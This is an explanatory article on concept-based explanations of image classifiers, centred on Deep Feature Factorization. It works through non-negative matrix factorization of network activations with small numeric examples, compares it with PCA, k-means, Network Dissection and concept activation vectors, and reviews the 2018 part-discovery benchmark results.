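# Deep Feature Factorization and concept-based explanations of image classifiers

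## What is a concept-based explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "shovel". Most are neural networks, which compute the scores using millions of learned numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. A concept-based explanation describes the decision in terms of visual patterns that people can name, such as stripes, a wheel or a patch of grass, and estimates how much each pattern contributed to the score. Researchers look for these patterns in the numbers that the network computes between the picture and the score. Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), a method from 2018, splits those internal numbers into a few recurring patterns and shows each one as a heat map over the image. Later methods relate such patterns to the classifier's decision.

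*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon, which ResNet50, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, classified as "shovel". An ordinary heat map shows which regions were important, but their location does not explain why the network confused an astronaut with a shovel. The CRAFT method produced separate maps for two patterns, which its designers call "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow. The training images probably contained no astronaut's trousers, so winter clothing may have been the closest pattern the network had learned.

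This explanation is plausible but could be wrong. ResNet50 doesn't output words, so a person chose the label "ski pants" after looking at image crops in which a pattern was strong. Someone else might have chosen "padded white cloth". Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that make sense to people are not necessarily the ones a model uses.

### Attribution maps and their limits

The ordinary heat map in the astronaut example is an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to one output. Some attribution methods compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. Others, including the one used for the astronaut's map, hide parts of the image and record how the score changes.

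A saliency map explains only one picture. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) give the example of two cat photographs, where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. The maps don't show how much ears matter to the class "cat" in general. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier findings that networks with randomised weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. If so, the maps can hardly reflect what a network learned.

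Kim and colleagues then tested whether people draw the right conclusion from attribution maps, using networks for which the right conclusion was known. They wrote a caption into each of a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. To learn which cue a network relied on, they removed the captions and measured its accuracy again, since a network that relied on the picture would still do well. Fifty people recruited online then looked at images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the model. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

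That experiment covered only two kinds of map and two of the four networks, so it does not show that attribution maps fail in general. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports a milder result from later user studies, in which the maps were enough to reveal a bias in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Fel proposes showing what the network detects as well as where. If that information exists, it must be in the layers between the pixels and the score.

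### From an image to a grid of activations

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In many image networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit's output for a given image is called its activation.

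The weights in a convolutional network form small filters, and the network applies each filter at every position in the image. Each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel, with high values where the local patch fits the filter and low or zero values elsewhere. A layer with 512 filters has 512 channels, all on the same grid of positions. Pooling layers shrink the grid between convolutional layers, so a position deep in the network depends on a larger part of the image than a position near the input.

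Concept methods split this block of numbers by grid position. The activations of all the channels at one position form a list called the activation vector. For a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels, stacking one image's vectors as rows gives a matrix A with 196 rows and 512 columns. Ten images give 1,960 rows. Some methods average over the grid first and keep one row per image crop. If the activations are taken after a ReLU, A has no negative entries.

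The chosen layer divides the network into an encoder g, which is everything up to that layer, and a head h, which is everything after it. For an image x, the full network computes f(x) = h(g(x)). The head outputs one logit per class, which is the class's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. This division lets a researcher alter the activations g(x), pass them to h, and see which logits change.

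Vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, produce a similar grid. They cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a vector, called a token. Their layers mix information between tokens through an operation called attention but keep one vector per patch, so these vectors can serve as the rows of A. Each vector is less closely tied to its location, because attention can bring in information from the far side of the image, while a single small filter cannot. Token activations can also be negative, which is a problem for methods that need a matrix without negative entries.

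### Matching single channels to labelled regions

In the simplest case, each channel would stand for one concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well channels match concepts. They assembled Broden, a set of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts (objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours), most of them pixel by pixel. For every channel, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarged the activation map to the size of the image, and kept the area above the threshold. They then compared this area with the labelled area of each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by their combined area. If a channel marks 300 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 200, and 100 belong to both, the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. The method sums the shared and combined areas over the whole data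 set before dividing.

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked human raters to check the labels of channels that people had been able to interpret in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

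Network Dissection's main limitation is that it cannot give a channel a name that is missing from Broden, however clear the pattern may be to a person. It also misses concepts that no single channel represents well, and there are probably many of these. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) observe in *Net2Vec* that a layer has a few hundred channels, while a network may need far more concepts than that to make sense of a complicated scene. Some concepts would then have to share channels.

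Fong and Vedaldi compared the best single channel for each Broden concept with a weighted combination of all the layer's channels, testing both on images not used to fit the weights. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts at outlining the concept and for 88.1% at detecting whether it was present. For some colours, combinations scored up to four times as high. Most of the exceptions had very few training examples or were tiny objects, which suggests that the weights were hard to fit more than that a single channel truly encoded the concept. Outlining performance peaked at 16 channels for objects and 128 for colours. Some concepts also shared a channel, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

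### Concepts as directions

A weighted combination of channels is a direction in activation space, which has one axis per channel. Suppose three channels respond to brown colour, grainy texture and curved edges, and that a patch of dirt has the activation vector (3, 3, 0), a bar of chocolate (3, 0, 1) and grey gravel (0, 3, 0). Neither the brown channel nor the grain channel can pick out dirt alone, because chocolate is just as brown and gravel just as grainy. Multiplying each activation vector entry by entry with the vector w = (1, 1, 0) and adding up the results gives 6 for dirt and 3 each for chocolate and gravel, so a threshold of 5 picks out the dirt. Here w is a concept vector, a direction that stands for one concept.

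Single channels are much easier to name than random directions. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256-dimensional activation space of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old ones, and found 80% fewer distinct concepts with a matching axis. Directions fitted to a concept usually match it better than single channels do. These methods still assume that a concept is a direction. Fong and Vedaldi list this assumption as a limitation of their own work, since a network could also encode a concept in a way that no weighted sum of channels recovers.

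The concept activation vector (CAV) of Kim and colleagues lets an analyst search for concepts outside a fixed set of labels. To study "striped", the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both through the encoder, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Training finds a vector w and a number b so that w · a + b is high for the activations a of striped pictures and low for the others. The CAV is w, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary where w · a + b = 0. In the original version, a has one entry for every channel at every position; later variants often average over positions first.

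A few examples can be enough. For one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search. They also sorted other pictures by their concept vectors to check what the vectors had captured. When they sorted photographs of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. A concept vector captures whatever separates the two sets of images, whether or not the analyst had it in mind. Even a random set of images yields a vector. To filter out meaningless vectors, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its TCAV score, a measure of its effect on a class, was consistent across runs.

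A CAV can represent a concept that is spread over many channels, and the analyst can choose any concept that pictures can illustrate. However, the method cannot find a concept that nobody thought to test. An analyst studying the class "shovel" would probably collect pictures of handles, blades and snow, but is unlikely to include ski pants. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, make the general point that several tested concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the critical one remains undiscovered.

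*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) separates methods that start from predefined concepts from methods that mine concepts from the activations. Deep Feature Factorization (DFF) is a mining method that uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to approximate the activations A by a product HW. Each of the k rows of W is a concept vector, and H records how strongly each concept is present at each position. DFF needs no labels beforehand, because people name the concepts afterwards by looking at the heat maps.

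### Does it recur, can people name it, does the model use it?

Three questions about a mined pattern are whether it recurs across images, whether people can name it, and whether the model uses it, meaning that the head's logits depend on how much of it is present. Factorization mostly provides evidence of recurrence, because a pattern that appears in many rows of A helps to rebuild the matrix. Testing whether people can name the pattern requires human judgement or a comparison with human labels. Only the model's use of the pattern is relevant to faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes rather than what looks sensible to a person.

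Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations and noted that a head which first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same outputs as before. Far fewer axes match a concept after the rotation, so a network can classify images equally well while computing with quantities that nobody can name.

A concept can also have a name that people accept without affecting the class score. In the three-channel example, suppose a class's logit is the brown activation minus the grain activation. The vector (1, 1, 0) detects dirt well, and people would accept that name for it, but a patch of dirt adds nothing to this logit, whether its activation is (3, 3, 0) or twice that, (6, 6, 0).

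A trained network can encode a feature that its last layer underuses. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examines classifiers whose training data contain spurious features, such as a background that often appears with a class but doesn't define it. The encoders had learned the features that do define the class, but the last layer could weight the spurious ones so heavily that the classifier failed on images without the usual pairing. Retraining only the last layer produced a model that relied mainly on the foreground. Since the encoder had not changed, its activations must already have contained the foreground features. This shows that the original last layer underused those features, not that it ignored them completely. A heat map of the foreground pattern would not have shown how much the last layer used it.

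*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) gives another reason for caution with classifiers such as the one behind a CAV. In a controlled experiment, the training images had three features, including one that determined the label and another that was only correlated with it. Training made the first feature easier to decode from the network's activations. The correlated feature generally stayed about as easy to decode as in an untrained network or became harder, and it became slightly easier only when the correlation was very strong. If a feature can already be decoded before training, a classifier that detects it afterwards is not evidence that the network learned to use it.

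*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that a system represents and information that its later computations use. It cites a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

Evidence that a classifier uses a concept has to come from an intervention, such as weakening a pattern in the activations and measuring the change in the logit. CRAFT ranks its concepts by this type of test, which is a better reason to take the "ski pants" concept in the astronaut image seriously than the fact that the name fits. If removing that concept's direction in activation space lowers the logit for "shovel", the direction mattered, but "ski pants" may still be the wrong name for it.

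## How does Deep Feature Factorization work?

DFF applies non-negative matrix factorization to the activations of a trained network and displays the result as heat maps. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk proposed it in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) to find regions that a network represents similarly across several images, such as the heads of all the elephants in a set of photographs. The method doesn't change the network. The analyst supplies the images and chooses a layer and the number of concepts to look for, k.

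### From activations to heat maps

The analyst first runs n images through the encoder and records the activations of the chosen layer, which has h × w positions and c channels. DFF stacks the activation vectors of all the images into one matrix A with n·h·w rows and c columns. The images can differ in size, since a larger image just adds more rows.

The next step is to find two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

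minimise ‖A − HW‖² subject to H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The expression ‖A − HW‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of A and HW. W has k rows and c columns, and each row is a concept vector. H has n·h·w rows and k columns, and each row holds the concept coefficients of one position. The activation vector at a position is approximately the sum of the k concept vectors, weighted by that position's coefficients.

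Ten images on a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels give a matrix A with 1,003,520 entries, but with k = 3, the factors H and W that approximate it have only 7,416 entries in total. Lee and Seung point out in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that a few vectors can approximate many data vectors well only if they capture structure in the data. In DFF, that structure consists of combinations of channels that are active together at many positions.

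Each column of H contains one concept's coefficient at every position of every image. DFF cuts the column into n pieces, one per image, and reshapes each piece into an h × w heat map of the concept. It then enlarges the maps to the size of the images by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values. An enlarged 14 × 14 map looks smooth, but its outlines are blurry because it is interpolated from only 196 values.

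All the images share the same W, so the first heat map of every image refers to the same concept vector. If an analyst factorized each image separately, the first concept in one image would not necessarily correspond to the first concept in another.

NMF needs a matrix without negative entries, and a layer that ends in a ReLU provides one. For other layers, the analyst has to change either the data or the method. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) applies a ReLU to the activations before running NMF, which discards any information in the negative values. Semi-non-negative factorization keeps the negative values by letting the concept vectors have entries of either sign, while still requiring the coefficients to be non-negative. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and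 Geva, 2025) uses this variant on the activations of language models.

### An example with four positions

Consider one image with a 2 × 2 grid and a layer with three channels. Suppose the first channel responds to brown, the second to green and the third to fine texture. The top left position shows fur, the top right shows fur that produces a stronger response, the bottom left shows grass, and the bottom right shows some of both. The activation vectors, which are the rows of A, are

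(2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2), (0, 3, 1), (2, 3, 2).

With k = 2, these four rows factor exactly. The concept vectors are (2, 0, 1), which is brown with some texture, and (0, 3, 1), which is green with some texture. The rows of H are (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For example, the row for the bottom right position is 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 2).

The first column of H is 1, 2, 0, 1. Laid over the image, it becomes a heat map with 1 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The second column becomes a map with zeros in the top row and ones in the bottom row. A person who saw the two maps over the photograph would probably call them "fur" and "grass", although the calculation didn't use those words.

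The texture channel is active at all four positions, so it doesn't help distinguish fur from grass. It appears in both concept vectors because NMF lets concepts share channels. The bottom right position also belongs to both concepts, which matters for the comparison with k-means below.

Real activations rarely factor exactly, and the heat maps don't show how much of A is left over. If k is reduced to 1 in the example, the best single concept vector leaves a squared error of about 14.3. The squared entries of A add up to 52, so more than a quarter of the total is left over. The concept's heat map is positive everywhere, with values of roughly 2.0 and 3.9 in the top row and 1.9 and 3.9 in the bottom row, so fur and grass have merged into one pattern.

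### How the computer finds H and W

There is no general formula that gives the best H and W directly. Collins and colleagues used the method of Lee and Seung, which starts from positive numbers, usually random, and improves H and W in turn. In the notation used here, the two updates are

H ← H ∘ (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ)

W ← W ∘ (HᵀA) / (HᵀHW)

where ∘ and / mean multiplication and division entry by entry, and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. For H, the numerator measures how strongly the actual activations at a position overlap with a concept vector, and the denominator measures the same overlap for the current approximation HW. If the approximation contains too little of the concept, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows. If it contains too much, the coefficient shrinks.

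In the example, suppose W is already correct and every entry of H starts at 1, which gives a squared error of 28. At the top left position, the activation vector (2, 0, 1) has overlaps of 5 and 1 with the two concept vectors, and the current approximation (2, 3, 2) has overlaps of 6 and 11. Dividing the first pair by the second gives new coefficients of 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and 1/11 ≈ 0.09, close to the correct values of 1 and 0. At the bottom right, both ratios equal 1, so the coefficients stay at their correct values of (1, 1). The squared error falls to about 1.15 after this update of H and to about 0.18 after a second.

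The updates keep every entry non-negative because they multiply non-negative numbers by ratios of non-negative numbers. Ordinary gradient descent, which moves each entry in small steps in the direction that lowers the error, could overshoot and push an entry below zero. Lee and Seung show that their rule is gradient descent with each entry's step size set to its current value divided by the denominator above, which turns the subtraction in gradient descent into a multiplication.

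These steps are not small, so a proof is needed to show that they don't raise the error. The proof holds one matrix fixed and builds a simpler, bowl-shaped function that lies on or above the error everywhere and touches it at the current values. The update moves to the bottom of this bowl. The error there is no higher than the bowl, and the bottom of the bowl is no higher than the error at the current values, so the error never rises.

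However, a procedure that never increases the error can still miss the best solution. With W fixed, the error is a convex function of H, so a solution that small changes can't improve is the best one for that W. The same is true of W with H fixed. But the error isn't convex in both together, as factoring the number 1 into h × w shows. Both h = 2, w = 0.5 and h = 0.5, w = 2 are perfect, but halfway between them, at h = w = 1.25, the product is about 1.56 and the error is positive. Lee and Seung therefore claim only a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve, although a quite different one might be better.

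An entry that starts at zero stays at zero even if a positive value would fit the data better, because any multiple of zero is zero. This is one reason to start from strictly positive numbers. The result can depend on those starting numbers, so two runs on the same activations can produce different concepts.

Researchers often find W on one set of images and then look for the same concepts in a new image. One way to do this is to keep W fixed and update only H, which avoids the problem of separate valleys. Mikriukov and colleagues use a shortcut, multiplying the new activations by the concept vectors to get AWᵀ, but this gives different results. For the top left position in the example, the shortcut gives 5 for fur and 1 for grass, whereas the factorization gives 1 and 0. The shortcut gives pure fur a nonzero grass score because the two concept vectors share the texture channel.

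### Why not PCA or k-means?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to approximate a matrix with a few factors. The form that Collins and colleagues compare with NMF minimises the same squared error, but it allows negative numbers and requires the rows of W to be perpendicular. K-means sorts the rows of A into k clusters and replaces each row with the average of its cluster. The result can also be written as HW, where the rows of W are the averages and each row of H has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The following table applies NMF, PCA and k-means to the four positions.

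| Position | Activation vector | NMF coefficients | PCA coefficients | k-means cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (2, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1.97, 1.06 | first |
| Top right | (4, 0, 2) | 2, 0 | 3.93, 2.13 | first |
| Bottom left | (0, 3, 1) | 0, 1 | 1.88, −2.54 | second |
| Bottom right | (2, 3, 2) | 1, 1 | 3.85, −1.48 | second |

The two PCA factors are approximately (0.73, 0.46, 0.51) and (0.54, −0.84, −0.01). They rebuild A exactly, just as NMF does, but they are hard to name. The top left position has no green activation, yet the first factor adds about 0.9 of green there and the second removes it. A reader who saw only the first factor's heat map would therefore think the fur contained something green. Collins and colleagues say this cancellation makes individual PCA factors hard to interpret. In NMF nothing can be subtracted, so one concept can't remove activation that another contributes.

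However, NMF can at best match PCA's accuracy, because no factorization has a lower squared error than PCA for a given k. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that NMF represents activations less efficiently, but report that in their experience its groups seem more independent and more meaningful. They don't support this with a measurement. Mikriukov and colleagues similarly describe NMF as more interpretable and PCA as numerically more efficient. Their version of PCA first subtracts the average activation vector, so its coefficients describe departures from the average.

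When the analyst increases k, PCA keeps its existing factors and adds new ones, whereas NMF solves the whole problem again, and the earlier concepts can disappear. In the example, NMF with k = 1 finds the same direction as the first PCA factor, (0.73, 0.46, 0.51). With k = 2, it finds the fur and grass vectors, neither of which points in that direction. Heat maps for k = 3 and k = 4 therefore come from separate factorizations, even where the maps for k = 4 look like a finer division of those for k = 3.

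K-means puts the two upper positions in one cluster, with average (3, 0, 1.5), and the two lower ones in another, with average (1, 3, 1.5). The squared error is 5. Unlike NMF, k-means doesn't show that the response to fur is twice as strong at the top right as at the top left, or that the bottom right contains fur as well as grass. Such overlap is likely to be common in a deep layer, where one position may cover the boundary between an animal and its background.

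Collins and colleagues nevertheless describe NMF as a kind of clustering and call each concept vector the centre of a cluster of activations. This analogy is useful if the clusters can overlap, but a concept vector need not be the average of any group of positions. In the example, the average of the two pure fur positions is (3, 0, 1.5), while the concept vector is (2, 0, 1). The two vectors differ only in length, and the length of a concept vector is arbitrary.

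### The scale of a heat map is arbitrary

Doubling the fur vector in the example to (4, 0, 2) and halving the fur coefficients to 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5 leaves the product HW unchanged. The same is true for any concept and any positive number, because multiplying a row of W by a number cancels out dividing the matching column of H by it. All these versions have the same squared error, so the error can't be used to choose between them. The order of the concepts is also arbitrary.

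Coefficients can safely be compared within one concept, but not between concepts. The fur coefficient at the top right is twice the one at the top left, whatever the scale. At the bottom right, the original coefficients for fur and grass are both 1, but after the rescaling they are 0.5 and 1, so grass appears to be twice as strong.

A convention can fix the scale, but different conventions give different results. One option is to give every concept vector length 1 and adjust the coefficients to match. The fur vector has length √5 ≈ 2.24 and the grass vector √10 ≈ 3.16, so the coefficients at the bottom right become 2.24 and 3.16. Each coefficient is now the length of the piece that its concept adds to the activation vector. Another option, convenient for drawing, is to divide each concept's map by its highest value, which again gives 0.5 and 1. The same position therefore has equal amounts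 of fur and grass, 41% more grass, or twice as much grass, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with the network.

Many displays colour each position by its strongest concept, so the borders between colours also depend on how the concept vectors are scaled. Even when all the vectors have length 1, the colours show only which concept has the most activation at each position, not which has the most influence on the class score.

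In this small example, only the scale and order of the concept vectors can change. Larger activation matrices may allow factorizations whose concept vectors differ in other ways.

### What the factorization leaves out

The factorization doesn't use the spatial arrangement of the positions. Collins and colleagues call A a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows only shuffles the rows of H in the same way. The objective doesn't reward heat maps for being connected or shaped like objects. When the maps do show compact regions, it must be because neighbouring positions have similar activation vectors. Shuffling the pixels of the photograph, however, would make the encoder compute different activations.

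The factorization doesn't use class labels, although they influence it indirectly because they shaped the encoder during training. An attribution map explains one chosen output, whereas a DFF heat map isn't tied to any output. Collins and colleagues see this as an advantage because DFF can pick out objects for which the network has no class. In one set of photographs, it separated pyramids from animals and people, although "pyramid" is not among the ImageNet classes on which the network had been trained. The results also depend on which images the analyst chooses. If the set contains only horses, the factorization may separate heads from legs, but with the same k and a mixed set, it may separate whole animals from backgrounds.

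DFF uses only the activations at the chosen layer, so it leaves out the classifier head. This is its most important omission for anyone who wants to explain a decision. If two classifiers have the same encoder but different heads, their encoder activations and DFF concepts are identical, even if one head relies on fur and the other on grass.

Squared error also gives most weight to channels with large values, which needn't be the channels that matter to the head. Suppose we multiply one ReLU channel's incoming weights and bias by 10, and divide the next layer's weights on that channel by 10. The network still produces the same logits for every image, but the same relative error in that channel now counts 100 times as much in ‖A − HW‖². Unless k is large enough to rebuild A exactly, the concepts can therefore change even though the classifier's behaviour has not.

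Olah and colleagues noticed that what a factorization can explain depends on which matrix is factorized. They recommend factorizing the activations to summarise what the network detected, the gradients to summarise what would change its output, and the attributions to summarise what caused its current output. DFF factorizes the activations, so its concepts describe what the network detected at a layer. Finding their effect on the class score requires a separate calculation.

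### Origins and present use

A Finnish group studied the same type of factorization in the 1990s under the name positive matrix factorization. It became widely known through Lee and Seung's *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999). They applied it to face photographs and found components that resembled parts of faces, such as noses and mouths. PCA and a clustering method related to k-means gave components that covered the whole face.

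In that work, each photograph was one data vector whose entries were pixels. A component was a fixed pattern of pixels, so a mouth component was useful only if the mouths were in roughly the same place in every picture. In DFF, each position is a data vector and the entries are channels, so a concept can appear anywhere in the image. Collins and colleagues also stress that DFF benefits from what the network has learned about rotation, scale and lighting. A leg can keep similar activations when it bends, even though its pixels change.

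Olah and colleagues applied NMF to the activations of a trained network before Collins and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no earlier proposal to do so. Their article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, appeared in the online journal Distill on 6 March 2018, about three months before the DFF preprint and six months before Collins and colleagues presented their paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Olah and colleagues flattened a layer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, into a matrix of positions and channels and factorized it with NMF, as DFF does. Their accompanying code also estimated how much each group of channels raised or lowered the score of a chosen class.

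They worked on one image at a time, though, and wrote that reusing the groups on another image would not be effective. DFF's new step was to factorize many images together so that they share one set of concept vectors. Collins and colleagues also compared the resulting maps with object parts that people had outlined. Both additions matter for concept-based explanation, because you can't tell from a single image whether a pattern recurs.

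Other researchers were working on similar ideas. *TreeView* (2016) had already grouped hidden units whose activations were distributed similarly across the training data, without using NMF. In June 2018, *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (Saini and Papalexakis) used updates like Lee and Seung's to factorize the input pixels and the activations of several layers together. It represented each image as a whole instead of splitting it into positions, so its factors linked groups of images to groups of units and did not locate parts within a picture. Saini and Papalexakis wanted to judge how well a network had been trained, and they found that activations from poorly trained networks were easier to rebuild with a few factors.

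DFF remains available in pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used package for explaining image networks. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* (Gildenblat and contributors, 2021) lists it among many attribution methods and describes it as NMF on the activations. The package can also label the factors automatically. Its example code passes each concept vector through the network's final classification layer, as if it were an image's activation vector. The code then converts the scores into probabilities and prints the most probable classes next to the heat map.

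This uses the classifier head, which DFF leaves out, but the labels need careful interpretation. The probabilities depend on the arbitrary length of the concept vector. If a vector gives two classes the logits 2 and 1, and the layer adds no constants, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. Doubling the vector changes them to 88% and 12%, although the factorization is equally good. The labels are also limited to class names. A factor that highlights car doors might be labeled "sports car", because ImageNet has a class for sports cars but none for car doors.

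## Do the factors match objects and parts that people name?

In 2018, Collins and colleagues tested DFF on networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, comparing its heat maps with objects and parts that people had outlined by hand. Other methods have since found parts better than DFF, partly because they use newer networks.

### Splitting a gymnast into parts

One test used iCoseg, a collection of 38 photo sets. Each set shows the same subject on a single occasion, with varying viewpoint, lighting and pose. Collins and colleagues chose five sets, each with 5 to 41 images, showing elephants, the Taj Mahal, pyramids, a gymnast and the Statue of Liberty. They divided the existing outlines of these subjects into parts, such as heads and legs, and factorized the activations of the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 with k from 1 to 4.

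With k = 1, the only factor covered most of the gymnast's body. With k = 2, one factor covered her midsection and the other her limbs. At k = 3, the arms and legs had separate factors, and at k = 4 a new factor covered the beam. The same factor covered the legs across pictures, even though their positions varied. Collins and colleagues conclude that the activations form a hierarchy, with a cluster for limbs inside a cluster for the body. But each k is a separate factorization, so this hierarchy comes from comparing the maps by eye.

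With k = 1, DFF can be compared with earlier methods for outlining an object that several images share, again using intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. DFF scored 65% on the elephants, and 76% after a post-processing step that aligns the maps with edges in the photographs. The best earlier method scored 75%. On the pyramids, DFF reached 70% with post-processing, against 57% for the only other method tested. It was far behind on the other three sets, with 51% against 91% on the Taj Mahal, 52% against 94% on the gymnast and 62% against 94% on the Statue of Liberty. Collins and colleagues call their results comparable to the earlier ones, but this is true of two of the five sets.

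### How a factor gets its name and score

IoU can only be computed for a definite region, so Collins and colleagues converted each factor's heat map into one by marking the pixels whose value reached the 75th percentile of that factor's values across the whole image set. This normally selects about a quarter of all the pixels, whatever the size of the object, which limits the possible IoU. An object that fills 60% of the pixels can't score above 25/60 ≈ 42%, and a part that fills 2% can't score above 2/25 = 8%.

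For most of the part scores, a labelled part was assigned to a factor if the factor's region covered more than half of that part. If several parts qualified, the score was the IoU between the factor's region and the union of those parts.

Suppose a factor marks 300 pixels of an animal photograph. It covers 80 of the 100 head pixels, 170 of the 300 torso pixels and 20 of the 100 leg pixels, and the other 30 are background. The coverage is 80% for the head, 57% for the torso and 20% for the legs, so the factor is labeled "head/torso". The head and torso together have 400 pixels, and the factor covers 250 of them, so the IoU is 250/(300 + 400 − 250) ≈ 56%. The IoU would be 25% with the head alone and 40% with the torso alone.

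The rule thus sets the target after the factor is known, and the target can be a combination of parts that nobody would have named beforehand, such as "door/headlight/licenseplate" for one car factor. The rule can also assign one part to two factors. For the elephants at k = 4, the factors were "torso/back/head" with an IoU of 58%, "head" with 36%, "torso" with 20% and "leg" with 16%. The factor with three parts scored much higher than those with a single part.

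### Locating objects and animal parts

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a harder test, because its objects vary much more and its photographs often contain several of them. Collins and colleagues factorized the images of each of its 20 classes separately with k = 1 and drew a box around the largest connected region in each map. A box counted as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box for that class exceeded 50%. On average, DFF located the object in 42.87% of cases, or 43.51% with post-processing. The best earlier method in the comparison, which also used a network's activations, reached 41.97%.

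This lead is small and uneven. Without post-processing, DFF did better than that method on eight classes and worse on eleven. Its results ranged from 79% for cats to 4% for chairs, so a factor that recurs across pictures of chairs evidently does not have to correspond to the chair.

The test on PASCAL-Parts, which adds part outlines to PASCAL photographs, compared DFF with three supervised methods on cows and horses. Instead of using the coverage rule, a person named the three factors after looking at the heat maps of five of the about 140 images. The table gives the IoU in percent.

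| Method | Cow: head | Cow: neck and torso | Cow: legs | Horse: head | Horse: neck and torso | Horse: legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part boxes with object outline | 26.8 | 53.8 | 11.2 | 37.3 | 60.4 | 27.5 |
| Part masks with object outline | 33.2 | 56.7 | 11.3 | 41.8 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Compositional model | 41.6 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 38.2 |
| DFF | 40.5 | 59.5 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 54.8 | 28.9 |
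| DFF with post-processing | 45.2 | 58.9 | 24.6 | 31.1 | 53.2 | 28.8 |

DFF makes none of the compositional model's built-in assumptions about the size, hierarchy and symmetry of parts, but it scored nearly as well on cows and, after post-processing, better on cow heads. On horses, DFF scored below all three supervised methods for the head and for the neck and torso. This comparison is the most convincing of the 2018 results because the factors were named from a few images but scored on the whole set.

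Low resolution lowered some scores, since each position on VGG-19's 14 × 14 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels. One aeroplane factor consistently highlighted the wheels but had a low IoU, which Collins and colleagues attribute to the coarse map. The percentile threshold probably contributed too, since wheels fill much less than a quarter of a picture.

### Choosing k and the layer

To compare values of k, Collins and colleagues used a stricter score, the average IoU between each factor and its single best-matching part, leaving out the background. On the iCoseg sets, the best k was between 3 and 5. They point out that this range depends partly on the labels, because as k grows, a factor for legs may split into one for ankles and one for thighs, and both score badly if the labels only contain "leg". In the motorbike images, two of the three factors at k = 3 matched "wheel", and in the heat maps, one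 covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom.

A low score can therefore mean that a factor is meaningless or that nobody labelled the region it covers. Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022), in *SegDiscover*, treat concept discovery as dividing images into regions without using labels, and they stress that the concepts found may or may not appear among human labels. Their example is the piece of wall between a vent and a door, which people see but don't think of naming.

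At k = 4, one of the factors for the motorbike images corresponded to people, who appear in 60% of the images. Most methods for locating the object that a set of images has in common would not have picked them out.

The scores also depend on the choice of layer. In VGG-19 they differed clearly between blocks of layers, but within a block a later layer was not always better. Other VGG networks gave similar results, but ResNet-101, a much deeper network, scored distinctly lower. Collins and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the deepest grid of a ResNet is coarser, at 32 times smaller than the image in each direction, compared with 16 times for the VGG layer. If so, the lower score would be little evidence about whether ResNet-101 represents parts.

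### Part discovery after DFF

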